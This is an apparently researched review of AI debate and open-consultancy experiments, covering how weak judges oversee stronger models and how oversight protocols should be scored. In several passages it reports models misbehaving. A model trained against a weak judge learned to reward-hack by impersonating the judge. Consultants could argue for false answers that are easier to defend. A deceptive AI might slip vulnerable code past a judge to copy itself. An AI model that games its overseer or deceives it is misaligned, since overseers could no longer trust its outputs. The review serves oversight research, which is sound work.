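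One round of debate worked as well as three, and a debater's first draft worked about as well as the best of its four drafts. Asking judges to write out their reasoning before deciding tended to lower their accuracy or make no difference. The researchers suggest that weak judges who reason for themselves pay less attention to the better reasoning in the debate.

The researchers also read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve were logic puzzles, and in 11 of these the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. The other 12 came from TruthfulQA. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the debater with the wrong answer had interpreted the question in a way that favored its answer. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a summary of the team's work, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) blame the judges for the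 disappointing results and call the debaters' arguments "quite good".

Better judges might therefore benefit more from the same debates. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers train and select models for answering questions directly, so judging a debate is a less familiar task. They suggest training the judges for it.

### Finding the strong model's score

The paper compares debate with "direct question answering", an easily misread term that means the judge answers without help from Gemini 1.5 Pro. For the three weaker judges, this baseline is therefore the unaided overseer's score (H).

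The paper does include the model-alone score (M), though, because Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the judges and also answered the questions directly. In a later part of the paper, where the AI chooses its own side, the researchers took its choices from these direct answers, which it gave with access to the text on the hidden-text tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro chose correctly on 88% of the hidden-text questions, 84% of those with nothing hidden and 71% of those with images. An overseer who always deferred to it would have scored the same percentages.

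| Group | Model alone (M) | Questions it got wrong | c must be more than | No correction rate is enough once f reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text | 88% | about 46 of 384 | 7.3 times f | 14% |
| Nothing hidden | 84% | about 102 of 640 | 5.3 times f | 19% |
| Images | 71% | about 37 of 128 | 2.4 times f | 41% |

Debate scored below deference in the first two groups. As a judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro was less accurate after a debate than when it answered directly with access to the text, if there was one. The weaker judges were generally less accurate than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so they almost certainly scored even further below deference. In the image group, the difference was too small to detect.

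The 88% somewhat overstates the model's ability. In one of the three hidden-text tasks, the text was an expert's explanation of the right answer. A model would not have such an explanation for a question that experts have not solved.

Kenton and colleagues say they would have counted it as strong evidence for debate if debate had helped judges do clearly better than they do unaided, or even as well as they do after reading the text. They do not mention judges doing better than the strong model.

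### Letting the AI choose its side

The part of the paper that reveals M tests a version of open consultancy, which Fabien Roger had proposed in March 2024. In *Open consultancy*, he describes a way to train an AI that may be trying to mislead people:

1. The AI chooses which answer to defend.
2. It writes a justification.
3. A non-expert reads the answer and the justification and estimates how likely the answer is to be right. The AI's reward is that estimate.

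After training, the developer asks the AI which answer it would defend and accepts that answer, so nobody needs to judge the justification at this stage. In ordinary consultancy, someone still has to judge an argument for a randomly assigned answer.

If the best case for the right answer convinces the non-expert more than the best case for the wrong one, even an AI inclined to mislead people gets more reward for defending the right answer, so training will push it to do so. Ordinary consultancy does better than guessing only under the same condition. The final step is still to defer to the model, but training has shaped the model's choices.

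Open consultancy could even beat debate. In one of Roger's examples, the judge understands only Spanish, the AI does not know this, and most of the quotes that would settle a question are in other languages. The judge has to guess when it can't read the quotes, so debate scores close to 50%. The trained consultant always does best by defending the right answer, in case the judge can read the quote, so accepting its choice gives the right answer every time. Debate does worse because the judge's weaknesses affect each verdict, while the consultant's training averages them out.

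A consultant can also work through a long calculation before it chooses which answer to argue for. A debater with an assigned answer has little reason to do this, because half the time the calculation would show that its answer is wrong.

Roger concluded that debate researchers should check whether their protocol improves on open consultancy, which is simpler. He noted that open consultancy is close to how developers already train chatbots on human ratings.

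### Khan's objection

Akbir Khan, the first author of the 2024 study of AI debates about hidden stories, disagreed with a central assumption of Roger's argument, that each answer is convincing to a fixed degree. Khan said this depends on the protocol. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A non-expert might accept either argument if they saw only that one. In a debate, they would see both and could accept only one, and the debaters could attack each other's reasoning.

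Khan therefore saw no reason to assume that the truth is easier to defend in consultancy. A consultant that wants to mislead people can choose the wrong answer whenever it is more convincing, while an assigned consultant has to defend the right answer half of the time. Khan expected this to matter most where the overseer lacks expertise, which is the situation scalable oversight is supposed to address.

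Roger accepted that debate would probably work better with very capable AIs, because how arguments counter each other matters more there. He thought only experiments could show on which tasks this begins to matter. He had estimated a 70% chance that open consultancy would beat debate on QuALITY if researchers trained the consultant.

### Why the first results looked wrong

Kenton and colleagues did not train the consultant in their version of open consultancy, and they counted the judge's verdict as the final answer. Their version therefore lacks the two features that Roger's argument depends on. They also ran no new conversations, because they already had two consultancies for each question, one for each answer. They kept the one in which the consultant defended the answer Gemini 1.5 Pro gave when asked directly.

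They created open debate in a similar way. In each existing debate, they labelled the debater defending Gemini 1.5 Pro's direct answer as the protagonist, while the other debater opposed that answer. Open debate therefore has almost the same overall accuracy as ordinary debate, but the labels show how judges responded when the model's answer was right and when it was wrong.

When the study first appeared online, weaker judges seemed to score about the same with open consultancy as they did alone on questions with nothing hidden. Roger had to combine two charts to see this, because the chart of these results left out the direct-answer scores. In an online comment, he called the result somewhat surprising, since weak judges would have scored higher by simply trusting the consultant. He tentatively suggested that the judges were too suspicious of it.

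The comment prompted the authors to check their code, and they found an error. The code should have used Gemini 1.5 Pro's direct answer to decide which consultancy to keep, but it used the weak judge's own direct answer. The weak judge was therefore reading a strong model's argument for the answer the judge would have given anyway. A judge that agrees with such a consultant gets exactly the same score as it does alone, which was the pattern Roger had noticed.

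Correcting the error raised the weak judges' accuracy in open consultancy to roughly Gemini 1.5 Pro's own accuracy. This was higher than their accuracy in debate, where the overall results did not change. The authors thanked Roger and updated the charts, and the published conference paper contains the corrected results.

The error would have been easier to spot if the original chart had included M. A consultant that chooses its own answer is right as often as the model alone, so a judge that nearly always agrees with it must score close to M. Weak judges scoring well below M while mostly agreeing with the consultant would have been a clear sign of an error.

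### How the judges matched the model

Open consultancy brought weak judges up to the accuracy of a much stronger model, but the corrected paper reports that the judges were equally convinced by the consultant whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Their accuracy therefore does not by itself show that the oversight worked.

Suppose a judge rejects the same share d of the model's right and wrong answers. With two options, rejecting a wrong answer always means choosing the right one, so the correction rate c and the false override rate f both equal d. The assisted score T is then

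T = M(1 − d) + (1 − M)d = M − (2M − 1)d

If M is above 50%, such a judge cannot score higher than the model, and can match it only by rejecting almost none of its answers. When M is 84%, rejecting one answer in ten lowers the judge's accuracy by 6.8 points. The judges therefore seem to have reached the model's accuracy by agreeing with it nearly every time.

They did so without a good reason to trust it. Their instructions were taken from ordinary consultancy and described a consultant who argues for "the correct or incorrect answer", so they did not know that this consultant was usually right. They may simply have found one-sided arguments hard to resist, as Khan's objection would predict.

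### Measuring the feedback instead of the answer

In their exchange with Roger, the authors defended counting the judge's verdict as the final answer because they wanted to know what feedback the consultant would get in training. They agreed that the consultant's own accuracy would be the better measure if the aim were to assess its performance.

In training, the judge's verdict determines the reward. A judge that accepts everything rewards right and wrong answers equally, so training does not steer the model toward right answers. Roger had made the same point in his proposal, where he warned against training non-experts to trust the consultant completely.

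For training, the useful quantity is how much more often the judge accepts right answers than wrong ones. On two-option questions, the judge accepts a share 1 − f of the right answers and 1 − c of the wrong ones, so the difference is c − f. The following rates are invented, but they show how accuracy and feedback can come apart when M is 84%:

| Judge | Right answers rejected (f) | Wrong answers rejected (c) | Accuracy (T) | c − f |
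|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts | 0% | 0% | 84.0% | 0 points |
| Open consultancy | 5% | 5% | 80.6% | 0 points |
| Open debate | 15% | 45% | 78.6% | 30 points |

The debate judge is the least accurate of the three and the only one whose feedback could teach the model anything.

Kenton and colleagues' results follow the same pattern. Compared with open consultancy, judges in open debate were much more likely to notice when the model had chosen the wrong answer, but did slightly worse when it had chosen the right one. Part of the improvement on wrong answers is unsurprising, since a judge that tossed a coin would reject half of them. But it would also reject half of the right answers, and the actual judges lost much less accuracy on right answers than they gained on wrong ones. Debate therefore seems to provide the better training signal, even where open consultancy produces more right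 answers.

Some of the disadvantage may come from forcing the second debater to object even when the first is right. The researchers suggest letting both debaters choose their positions freely. In *When does debate help a weak judge* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal let the second debater agree with the first.

### How far the defence goes

The defence explains why the judge's verdict matters, but it doesn't justify reporting only overall accuracy, as most of the paper's comparisons do. Overall accuracy ranks the three judges in the table in the wrong order for training. Accuracy split by whether the model was right is better evidence, and it is available only because the researchers recorded the model's own answers.

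M also shows that most of the answers the model would be penalised for are right, since the debate judge in the table rejects about 13 right answers and 7 wrong ones per 100 questions. Whether a model could still learn from this feedback depends on why the judge makes mistakes. If the judge rejects right answers at random, the model still gets more reward on average for being right. If it always rejects the right answer to the same questions, the model will learn to answer those questions wrongly. The split by correctness can't distinguish these cases, but judging many debates about each question could.

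The split results also show that judges in consultancy were less accurate when Gemini 1.5 Pro had chosen a wrong answer itself than when the researchers had assigned it one. Kenton and colleagues think this is because the model makes its own mistakes mostly on hard questions, whereas assigned wrong answers are spread over easy and hard ones. Experiments with assigned answers may therefore overstate how often judges would correct the model's own mistakes. The estimates for these mistakes are also less certain, since there were only about 46 such questions in the hidden-text group and 37 with images.

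In the discussion of Roger's proposal, a debate researcher gave a related reason for starting judges at even odds. If a model is already 90% accurate, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it "while not supervising it at all", which makes it harder to see how much information a protocol provides. The researcher hoped that debate-trained models would be more accurate than ordinary ones, but treated this as a separate question. They also suggested that overseers in practice could focus on the model's likely errors, where the odds would be closer to even. But those errors are difficult to find. In Jain's larger study of human-AI teams, GPT-5-mini's confidence was a poor guide to its errors.

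If the model in the table deliberately answered half of the questions wrong, deferring to it would score 50%. The debate judge would score 65% if its rejection rates stayed the same. But those rates might not hold for a deceptive model, because Kenton and colleagues, like Khan and colleagues, used debaters whose training had rewarded honesty.

The study involved no training, so it measures the feedback a model would receive at the start of training and cannot show what the model would learn from it. Roger agreed that the accuracy of trusting an honest consultant is not evidence about training either. He wanted researchers to train a consultant to be as convincing as possible, let it choose its side, and see whether it starts defending answers it believes are wrong because they are easier to argue for. A stricter version would add a small reward for bad answers. If the consultant still chose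 good ones, the judge's feedback would actually be encouraging honesty.

Shah and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the DeepMind team was training models to be better judges and planned to train debaters afterwards. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) report that the team's oversight group now works mostly on debate experiments but has not published them yet.

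## The proposal to score protocols by how they reward honesty

A judge who accepts every answer from a mostly honest model will usually be right, but would reward a lie as readily as the truth. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) concludes that accuracy is the wrong way to score oversight protocols if the aim is to make AIs honest. It proposes scoring a protocol by how much more it rewards an AI for arguing for a true answer than for a false one. The paper's argument against accuracy also applies to comparisons with the model alone.

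### OpenTrust

Sudhir and colleagues' main example is an imaginary protocol called OpenTrust. The AI chooses its answer freely and the judge believes it with complete certainty, so the protocol provides no oversight. They still expect it to be more accurate than any protocol in which a weak judge evaluates a strong model, because current models are mostly truthful. On a sample of grade-school maths problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, chose to argue for the right answer over 90% of the time.

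OpenTrust amounts to deferring to the model, so its accuracy is the model-alone score, M. If the argument is right, a protocol may score lower than the model alone only because today's models happen to be honest.

The claim about "any" protocol is too strong. The people who reviewed default judgments with AI help beat the AI alone, and so did the 2022 participants on MMLU and QuALITY. But the argument requires only that complete trust score well without any oversight, as it nearly did for the weak judges in open consultancy in the 2024 Google DeepMind study.

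### Objections to the usual baselines

Sudhir and colleagues also object to both baselines that debate researchers normally use. When the debaters can read a story and the judge can't, the unaided judge has less information than the judge of a debate, so almost any protocol that passes on some of the story will look good. They think the problem is more general, because protocols differ in how much information or intelligence they give the judge, and it isn't obvious how to adjust for this.

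Consultancy avoids part of this problem, since the judge hears from an informed AI. But Sudhir and colleagues agree with Kenton and colleagues that it is a weak baseline. They say that beating it shows only that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. They think this is worth knowing but helps little in finding the best protocol.

Open consultancy removes this handicap, but Sudhir and colleagues object that its results depend heavily on how current models behave, and a superhuman AI might behave differently.

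### The agent score difference

Their alternative starts with a question that has one true and one false answer. The researchers run the protocol twice, telling the AI to argue for the true answer in one run and the false answer in the other. In each run, they record the probability that the judge gives to the answer the AI argued for. Call these probabilities p(true) and p(false). The agent score difference, or ASD, is

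ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

If the judge gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 when the AI argues for it, and gives the false answer 0.6 when the AI argues for that, the ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The AI gets a higher reward for being truthful, so training it on the judge's verdicts should push it towards honesty. Under OpenTrust both probabilities are 1, so the ASD is 0 and the AI has no incentive to argue for the true answer. A negative ASD means that the AI gets a higher reward for lying.

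The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 1. In the example they add up to 1.4, because the judge tends to believe whichever argument it hears. In a debate between two copies of the same model that speak simultaneously, both runs give the judge the same kind of transcript, so the probabilities do add up to 1 and the ASD is just another way of scoring how well the judge did.

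The unaided judge also becomes a baseline for this measure. In the baseline, an AI earns reward for agreeing with what the judge already believed, roughly as in supervised learning from the judge's own answers. If a protocol's ASD is no higher than the baseline's, the AI's arguments have not improved the incentive to be honest.

The ASD is closely related to c − f, the earlier measure of how useful a judge's feedback is for training. But c and f are measured on different questions, and the questions the model gets wrong are usually harder. The ASD compares two answers to the same question, so differences in difficulty don't distort it. However, the false answers are assigned, and the 2024 DeepMind results suggest that judges catch assigned errors more easily than the model's own mistakes.

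### The experiment

Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school maths problems from GSM8K, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a plausible wrong answer to each question. They tested five agent set-ups: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. The judge never had a calculator.

The researchers compared debate and consultancy with the unaided judge and with a protocol they call Propaganda, in which the judge reads an argument for one answer and can't ask questions. Propaganda is meant to represent ordinary training on human ratings.

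To avoid infinite values, they replaced the logarithms with Brier scores. In the form the paper gives, the ASD simplifies to twice the difference between p(true) and p(false), so it ranges from −2 to 2.

| Protocol | Agent score difference | Expected judge score |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 1.37 to 1.42 | −0.16 to −0.14 |
| Unaided judge | 1.24 | −0.24 |
| Propaganda | 1.23 | −0.34 |
| Consultancy | 0.28 to 0.37 | −0.63 to −0.55 |

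The ranges cover four versions each of debate and consultancy. The versions differ in the number of turns, who speaks first, and whether the debaters speak at the same time. Higher is better in both columns.

Debate ranked first, but its lead over the unaided judge was small. The scores imply that the judge gave the true answer an average probability of 81% without help and 84–86% after a debate. They don't show whether debate beat deference, because the average probability doesn't determine how often the judge was right. Given these scores, debate judges could have been right either more or less than 90% of the time.

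Consultancy did far worse than the unaided judge. Sudhir and colleagues think that questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate, since in Propaganda the judge also hears only one side but asks no questions. But the two protocols also used different prompts. The consultant was told to answer questions "with the sole goal of convincing them of your answer", while the AI in Propaganda was given the debaters' prompt and so was told that an opponent would argue for the other side. The experiment can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the prompts.

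The calculator was meant to represent a new kind of advantage over the judge, but it may have been of little use. The instructions for writing wrong answers called for conceptual mistakes and discouraged arithmetic errors because the debaters would have calculators.

The same three researchers had found less support for debate a year earlier. *Inference-Only Debate Experiments Using Math Problems* (Panickssery, Sudhir and Kaunismaa, 2024) also used 100 GSM8K questions, with four judges and seven debaters. Debate didn't consistently beat the unaided judge and beat consultancy only slightly. The new measure is unlikely to explain why debate did better in 2025, because it ranks debate and the unaided judge by the probability the judge gives to the true answer. The change in judge, debaters or wrong answers is a likelier explanation. Debate's lead needs to be replicated, because the later study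 used only one judge.

### The expected judge score

A protocol could reward honesty and still leave the judge poorly informed, so Sudhir and colleagues also define a combined measure, the expected judge score. It averages the judge's score when the AI argues for the truth, S(true), and when it argues for the falsehood, S(false):

Expected judge score = q × S(true) + (1 − q) × S(false)

The weight q is how often the AI would choose to argue for the truth, given what it gains by doing so:

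q = e^(ASD/β) / (1 + e^(ASD/β))

The number β sets how closely the AI follows its incentives. When β is close to zero, the AI always argues for the answer that earns it more reward, but when β is very large, it picks a side at random, as in ordinary consultancy.

If the judge gives the true answer 0.8 when the AI argues for it, and the false answer 0.6 when the AI argues for that one, then the truth gets 0.4 when the AI lies. The score is the probability the judge gives the truth. The expected score is 80% if the AI always follows the incentive and argues for the truth, and 60% if it picks a side at random. With β at 1, the value the researchers used, the AI argues for the truth 57% of the time and the expected score is 63%.

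Under OpenTrust the ASD is zero, so the formula predicts that the AI will tell the truth half of the time and the judge will score 50%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer over 90% of the time. The formula leaves out any honesty the model already has from its earlier training. This is sensible for judging a protocol meant for future models, which may lack that honesty. A developer who wants to know how accurate today's model will be under the protocol needs to measure how often the model tells the truth.

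### What follows for the comparison with the model alone

A protocol can reward honesty without beating the model alone, as the DeepMind results also suggested. So an assisted score T below M doesn't by itself show that the protocol would be useless for training.

The argument is less damaging to the older debate studies than it first seems. Most of their results come from assigned sides, and a judge who believed everything under that rule would score only 50%. When each side is assigned half of the time, the judge's average probability for the truth is

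(p(true) + 1 − p(false)) / 2

This rises and falls exactly with the difference between the two probabilities, and so with the Brier version of the ASD. Those studies were therefore already measuring something close to the incentive for honesty. When the AI chooses its own side, OpenTrust is a problem for using accuracy as a measure.

The logarithmic version can rank protocols differently. If a sceptical judge gives the true answer 0.10 and the false one 0.05, the ASD is 0.69. That is more than twice the ASD for the judge who gives 0.8 and 0.6, even though the gap is 5 points rather than 20. Which ranking is right depends on how the developer turns the judge's probabilities into rewards.

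### When a good incentive comes with worse answers

A high ASD doesn't show that a protocol's answers are worth using. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 two-option questions correctly when asked freely. Two copies of it then debate each question before a weaker judge, who gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 on 75 questions and 0.4 on the other 25. The ASD is 1.39 on the 75 questions and −0.41 on the 25, an average of 0.94, but the judge favors the true answer on 15 fewer questions than the model answered correctly by itself.

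| | Debate | Deference |
|---|---|---|
| Average agent score difference | 0.94 | 0 |
| Right answers out of 100 | 75 | 90 |

For training, debate is clearly better. The judge's mistakes matter less because users will see the trained model's answers, not the judge's verdicts. But if someone acts on the verdicts, for example to label data or decide whether code is safe to run, debate gives 15 fewer right answers per 100 than deference while the model is honest. Deference would lose this advantage only if the model gave the opposite of what it believed on more than about 19% of the questions, assuming the debate judge did no worse against such a model.

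Sudhir and colleagues describe scalable oversight as a way both to train models and to catch false or harmful outputs after deployment. Deciding when to overrule a deployed model requires knowing how often the model is wrong, as well as whether the judge can tell true arguments from false ones.

The average ASD also hides the 25 questions on which lying scores higher than honesty. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work also measure the worst-case ASD, because a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge could let a dangerous AI copy itself elsewhere.

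### Models that lie on request

The ASD requires an assumption about how a dishonest AI would argue, though not about which answer an AI would choose. The researchers obtained p(false) by telling ordinary models to defend false answers, and they acknowledge that their results depend on current models simulating dishonesty "reasonably well".

Some evidence suggests that instructions to persuade have little effect. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges on wrong answers with and without explanations. On average, the share of wrong answers that judges rejected fell by 12.7 percentage points with an ordinary plausible explanation and by 12.5 with a deliberately persuasive one. Perhaps any fluent explanation misleads these judges about equally, or perhaps the models writing the explanations don't become much more deceptive when asked. In the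 second case, an experiment that used models prompted to lie would understate p(false) and make the protocol look safer than it is.

Training adds a further difficulty, because a model can learn what fools a particular judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, using verdicts from a weaker Gemini judge as the reward. When the judge read only the model's solution, the model learned to exploit the judge, and its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, almost all of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or an opponent.

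When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for longer. The trained model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. In this setup, the model's score on its own after training is the measure of how well the protocol works.

These results cast doubt on using the ASD to predict how protocols will work with more capable models. Sudhir and colleagues had tested whether agents that earned more reward from the judge also produced a higher ASD, and found a positive trend for Propaganda. But in the DeepMind experiment's solution-only training, which is much like Propaganda, the judge got worse as the model got better at earning reward. The tasks and models differed, and the 2025 trend rested on only five agent set-ups, none of which had been trained against the judge.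 An ASD measured before training may therefore be a poor guide to the incentive for honesty after the model has learned the judge's weaknesses.

The DeepMind experiment also supports part of the argument for measuring incentives. In some runs, the researchers told the model to give wrong answers, but training on the judge's verdicts brought its accuracy back to a peak similar to that of the other runs. They call this "a relatively mild stress test", since a prompt is easier to override than dishonesty the model has learned. The reward also overrode instructions to be fair, as critics told to confirm correct solutions ended up as adversarial as critics told to attack every solution.

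Rewards designed to favour honesty may fail to produce honest behaviour. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small models on a form of debate in which one AI breaks a claim into parts and another estimates how likely each part is to be true. Although the rewards favour honesty in theory, the models learned to exploit weaknesses in the estimates or settled into uninformative behaviour. Guan and Hou argue that the models' size doesn't fully explain the failure, but they started from a model with only about one billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger ones.

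### Later studies and their measures

The ASD seems to have had little influence on how later studies score protocols. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites Sudhir and colleagues for giving agents tools that the judge lacks, but still measures judge accuracy and uses ordinary consultancy as a baseline. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* makes two of the same objections as Sudhir and colleagues. It uses open consultancy because forcing a consultant to defend an answer it wouldn't endorse can make the baseline artificially weak, and it avoids plain accuracy because it would favour a judge who always gives the same verdict.

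One recent protocol shows why the OpenTrust objection still matters. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which two AIs that disagree look for the source of their disagreement and may change their answers. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with this protocol, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate. But the researchers assume that the AIs reason reliably, and in their theory, when the two usually reach agreement, the result depends mainly on the AIs and only weakly on the judge. If both AIs settled on a false answer, the judge would almost always accept it. Comparing accuracy can't reveal this weakness while the AIs are honest, but an ASD could if the researchers had both AIs argue for the same false answer.

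*Synthetic scalable oversight* proposes keeping judge accuracy as the measure but applying it only after the debaters have finished training. To make this practical, it would replace language models with tiny agents that choose which claims to reveal from an artificial network of arguments. The right verdict is whatever the judge would conclude after seeing the whole network. The agents would learn to mislead the judge whenever doing so was rewarded, without being told to. So far the researchers have built and tested such networks only for AIs collaborating on mathematical proofs, and the version for debate remains a proposal.

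## Two debate studies from 2026

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published by Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal in May 2026, uses a measure on which a judge who trusts everything scores badly, even if that judge can score well on accuracy. Its appendices contain enough data to compare the judges with the strong model alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October, gives no score for its debaters, so it allows that comparison only indirectly.

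### Labelling a solution

In the May study, a strong model writes a solution to a problem, and a critic, which is another copy of the same model, agrees or disagrees with it. The overseer is a weaker judge that reads the problem, the solution and the exchange between the two copies, then labels the solution right or wrong without having to find the right answer itself. Nothing is hidden from the judge, and neither copy has to defend a view it rejects. The main baseline is open consultancy, in which the solver defends its own solution without a critic.

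The researchers used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that links them and apply it to a new grid. A program is correct if it passes hidden tests, and a puzzle answer is correct if it matches a hidden grid.

| Strong model / judge | Task | Strong model solves | Judge solves | Gain from debate |
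|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points (p = .23) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (p = .93) |

The gains are relative to open consultancy and are in points of macro-F1, which is explained below. They come mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. On the logic puzzles, hearing only the solver's defence made judges less likely to reject right solutions but more likely to accept wrong ones. Adding the critic reversed much of the increase in wrong solutions accepted, with little increase in right solutions rejected.

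The size of the gain depends on the judge and its instructions. The larger Qwen pair's gain fell from 14 points to 7.3 when the researchers removed instructions telling the judge to distrust the solver's defence and construct its own check. Those instructions had hurt the judge in consultancy and made little difference in debate. With the 122B model as judge, the gain was 3.3 points with the original instructions and 1.9 without them, and the latter could be chance (p = .12).

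### When a critic helps

The researchers found that debate helped when two conditions held. The critic had to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution, and the judge had to check the critic's objections for itself.

One programming problem asked for a tree with a given number of nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The solver's program treated some impossible totals as possible. Without a critic, the judge ran through the examples in the problem statement, found no fault and accepted the program. When there was a critic, the judge learned that the smallest possible total for three nodes is five. It then tried a total of three, and the program failed.

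The gpt-oss judge handled a similar objection badly. The critic correctly identified that a program gave the wrong output when its input was zero. The judge cited a special case for zero that the program didn't have, and accepted the program with 99% confidence.

The researchers had Claude Opus review the judges' correct verdicts and count how many involved real checking. In the three pairs that gained from debate, at least 91% did in both versions that included a critic. The rate for the gpt-oss judge was 82% in consultancy but 31% in debate, and the rate for the smallest Qwen judge fell from 67% to 53%. No person has verified these counts, although the drop for gpt-oss is too large for small errors in the review to explain.

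It is harder to tell whether both conditions matter, because there are only five pairs and the two that failed one condition also failed the other. The pairs that gained also include the most capable models, so general ability could explain their gains.

Results from February make capability a plausible factor. Elasky and Nakasako tested GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano as its judge, and two small Qwen models. Debate gave less accurate verdicts than consultancy in 11 of 16 comparisons, and judges generally did at least as well when they saw only the solutions. In one coding format, two debaters each proposed a solution. When both were wrong, the judge's verdicts were 11% accurate after debate and 62% accurate after consultancy. The May paper attributes much of this failure to ambiguous problems and faulty tests. But the models, problems and measure all changed between the two studies, so the improvement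 has no single clear cause.

### One critique does most of the work

In the three pairs that gained, judges did about as well with only the solution and the critic's opening as with the full debate, and gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time. For the larger Qwen pair, macro-F1 was 0.846 with the opening alone and 0.833 with the rebuttals, and using the opening alone cost about a third as much per problem. A second consultant defending its own solution did not have the same effect, so the benefit doesn't come simply from giving the judge more to read.

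This result concerns labels, and rebuttals could still be useful in training. The May study trained no models on its labels.

### Accepting every solution

A judge who labels solutions defers to the solver by accepting all of them. This policy is exactly as accurate as the solver, so it is 73.7% accurate with the larger Qwen model.

Macro-F1, which the researchers used instead of plain accuracy, is the average of two scores, one for right solutions and one for wrong ones:

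F1 (right) = 2 × right solutions accepted / (2 × right solutions accepted + all errors)

F1 (wrong) = 2 × wrong solutions rejected / (2 × wrong solutions rejected + all errors)

If 737 of 1,000 solutions are right, a judge who accepts them all makes 263 errors and gets an F1 of 1,474 / 1,737, or 0.85, for right solutions. The judge rejects no wrong solutions, so the F1 for wrong solutions is zero and the average of the two, the macro-F1, is about 0.42. In general, accepting every solution gives a macro-F1 of M / (1 + M), where M is the solver's accuracy. That is always below 0.5, even for a solver that is right 99% of the time.

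A coin toss would be right only half of the time on the same solutions, but its macro-F1 would be higher, at about 0.47. Julian Michael raised a version of this problem in the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge*, the researchers' post about the study. He worried that macro-F1 favours a judge who accepts and rejects in more equal numbers, even if that judge is guessing, and asked for the accuracies.

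The researchers replied that guessing could not explain their result. The larger Qwen pair's judge accepted 79% of solutions in debate and 86% in consultancy. Judges who guessed at those rates would score 0.498 and 0.487, a gap of about one point, whereas the actual gap was 14. The researchers also tried Youden's J, which equals c − f and is zero for any judge who guesses. Like the agent score difference of Sudhir and colleagues, it does not reward blanket acceptance. Debate still showed gains on this measure.

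The choice of measure still affects how large a gain looks. On maths problems, which the researchers added in June, debate raised the larger Qwen pair's macro-F1 by 15.5 points over consultancy but its accuracy by only 2.5. The gpt-oss pair also gained on maths, but its judge did just as well when it saw the solution alone as when it saw a debate. Debate beat consultancy there partly because consultancy's one-sided defence made the judge worse.

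### The judges' plain accuracy

The appendix to the May paper gives each judge's error rate and how often the critic was right, so the accuracies can be worked out:

| Strong model / judge | Accept every solution | Judge sees solution only | Judge after consultancy | Judge after debate | Critic's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 78.3% | 80.5% | 87.9% | 89.3% |
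| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 75.8% | 80.8% | 91.7% | 90.8% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 63.0% | 69.7% | 80.7% | 78.2% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 83.1% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 74.9% | 76.4%* | 77.6% | 76.3% |

\* This figure comes from a larger set of 1,138 problems.

After a debate, every judge was 12 to 29 points more accurate than a policy of accepting every solution. The judges rejected 53% to 78% of the wrong solutions and at most 12% of the right ones. Even without help, every judge also beat that policy. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight, but checking a finished grid against the examples is easier than producing one.

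Beating the model at labelling is a smaller achievement than beating it at answering, because rejecting a faulty program leaves the problem unsolved. On a two-option question, rejecting the wrong answer also identifies the right one. After a debate, the larger Qwen pair's judge accepted 79% of the programs, and 89% of those worked. That helps someone who can discard doubtful programs or who wants to reward only good ones. But someone who needs a program for every problem still has a working one for 73.7% of them.

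The last column is a harder test. The critic is the strong model doing the same task as the judge, so its accuracy is also a "model alone" score. After a debate, the judges' accuracy ranged from 1.4 points below the critic's to 3.4 points above it. The largest advantage was in the gpt-oss pair, whose judge was already more accurate than the critic before the debate. Where debate helped most, an overseer could have done about as well by asking the strong model to check the solution and accepting its verdict.

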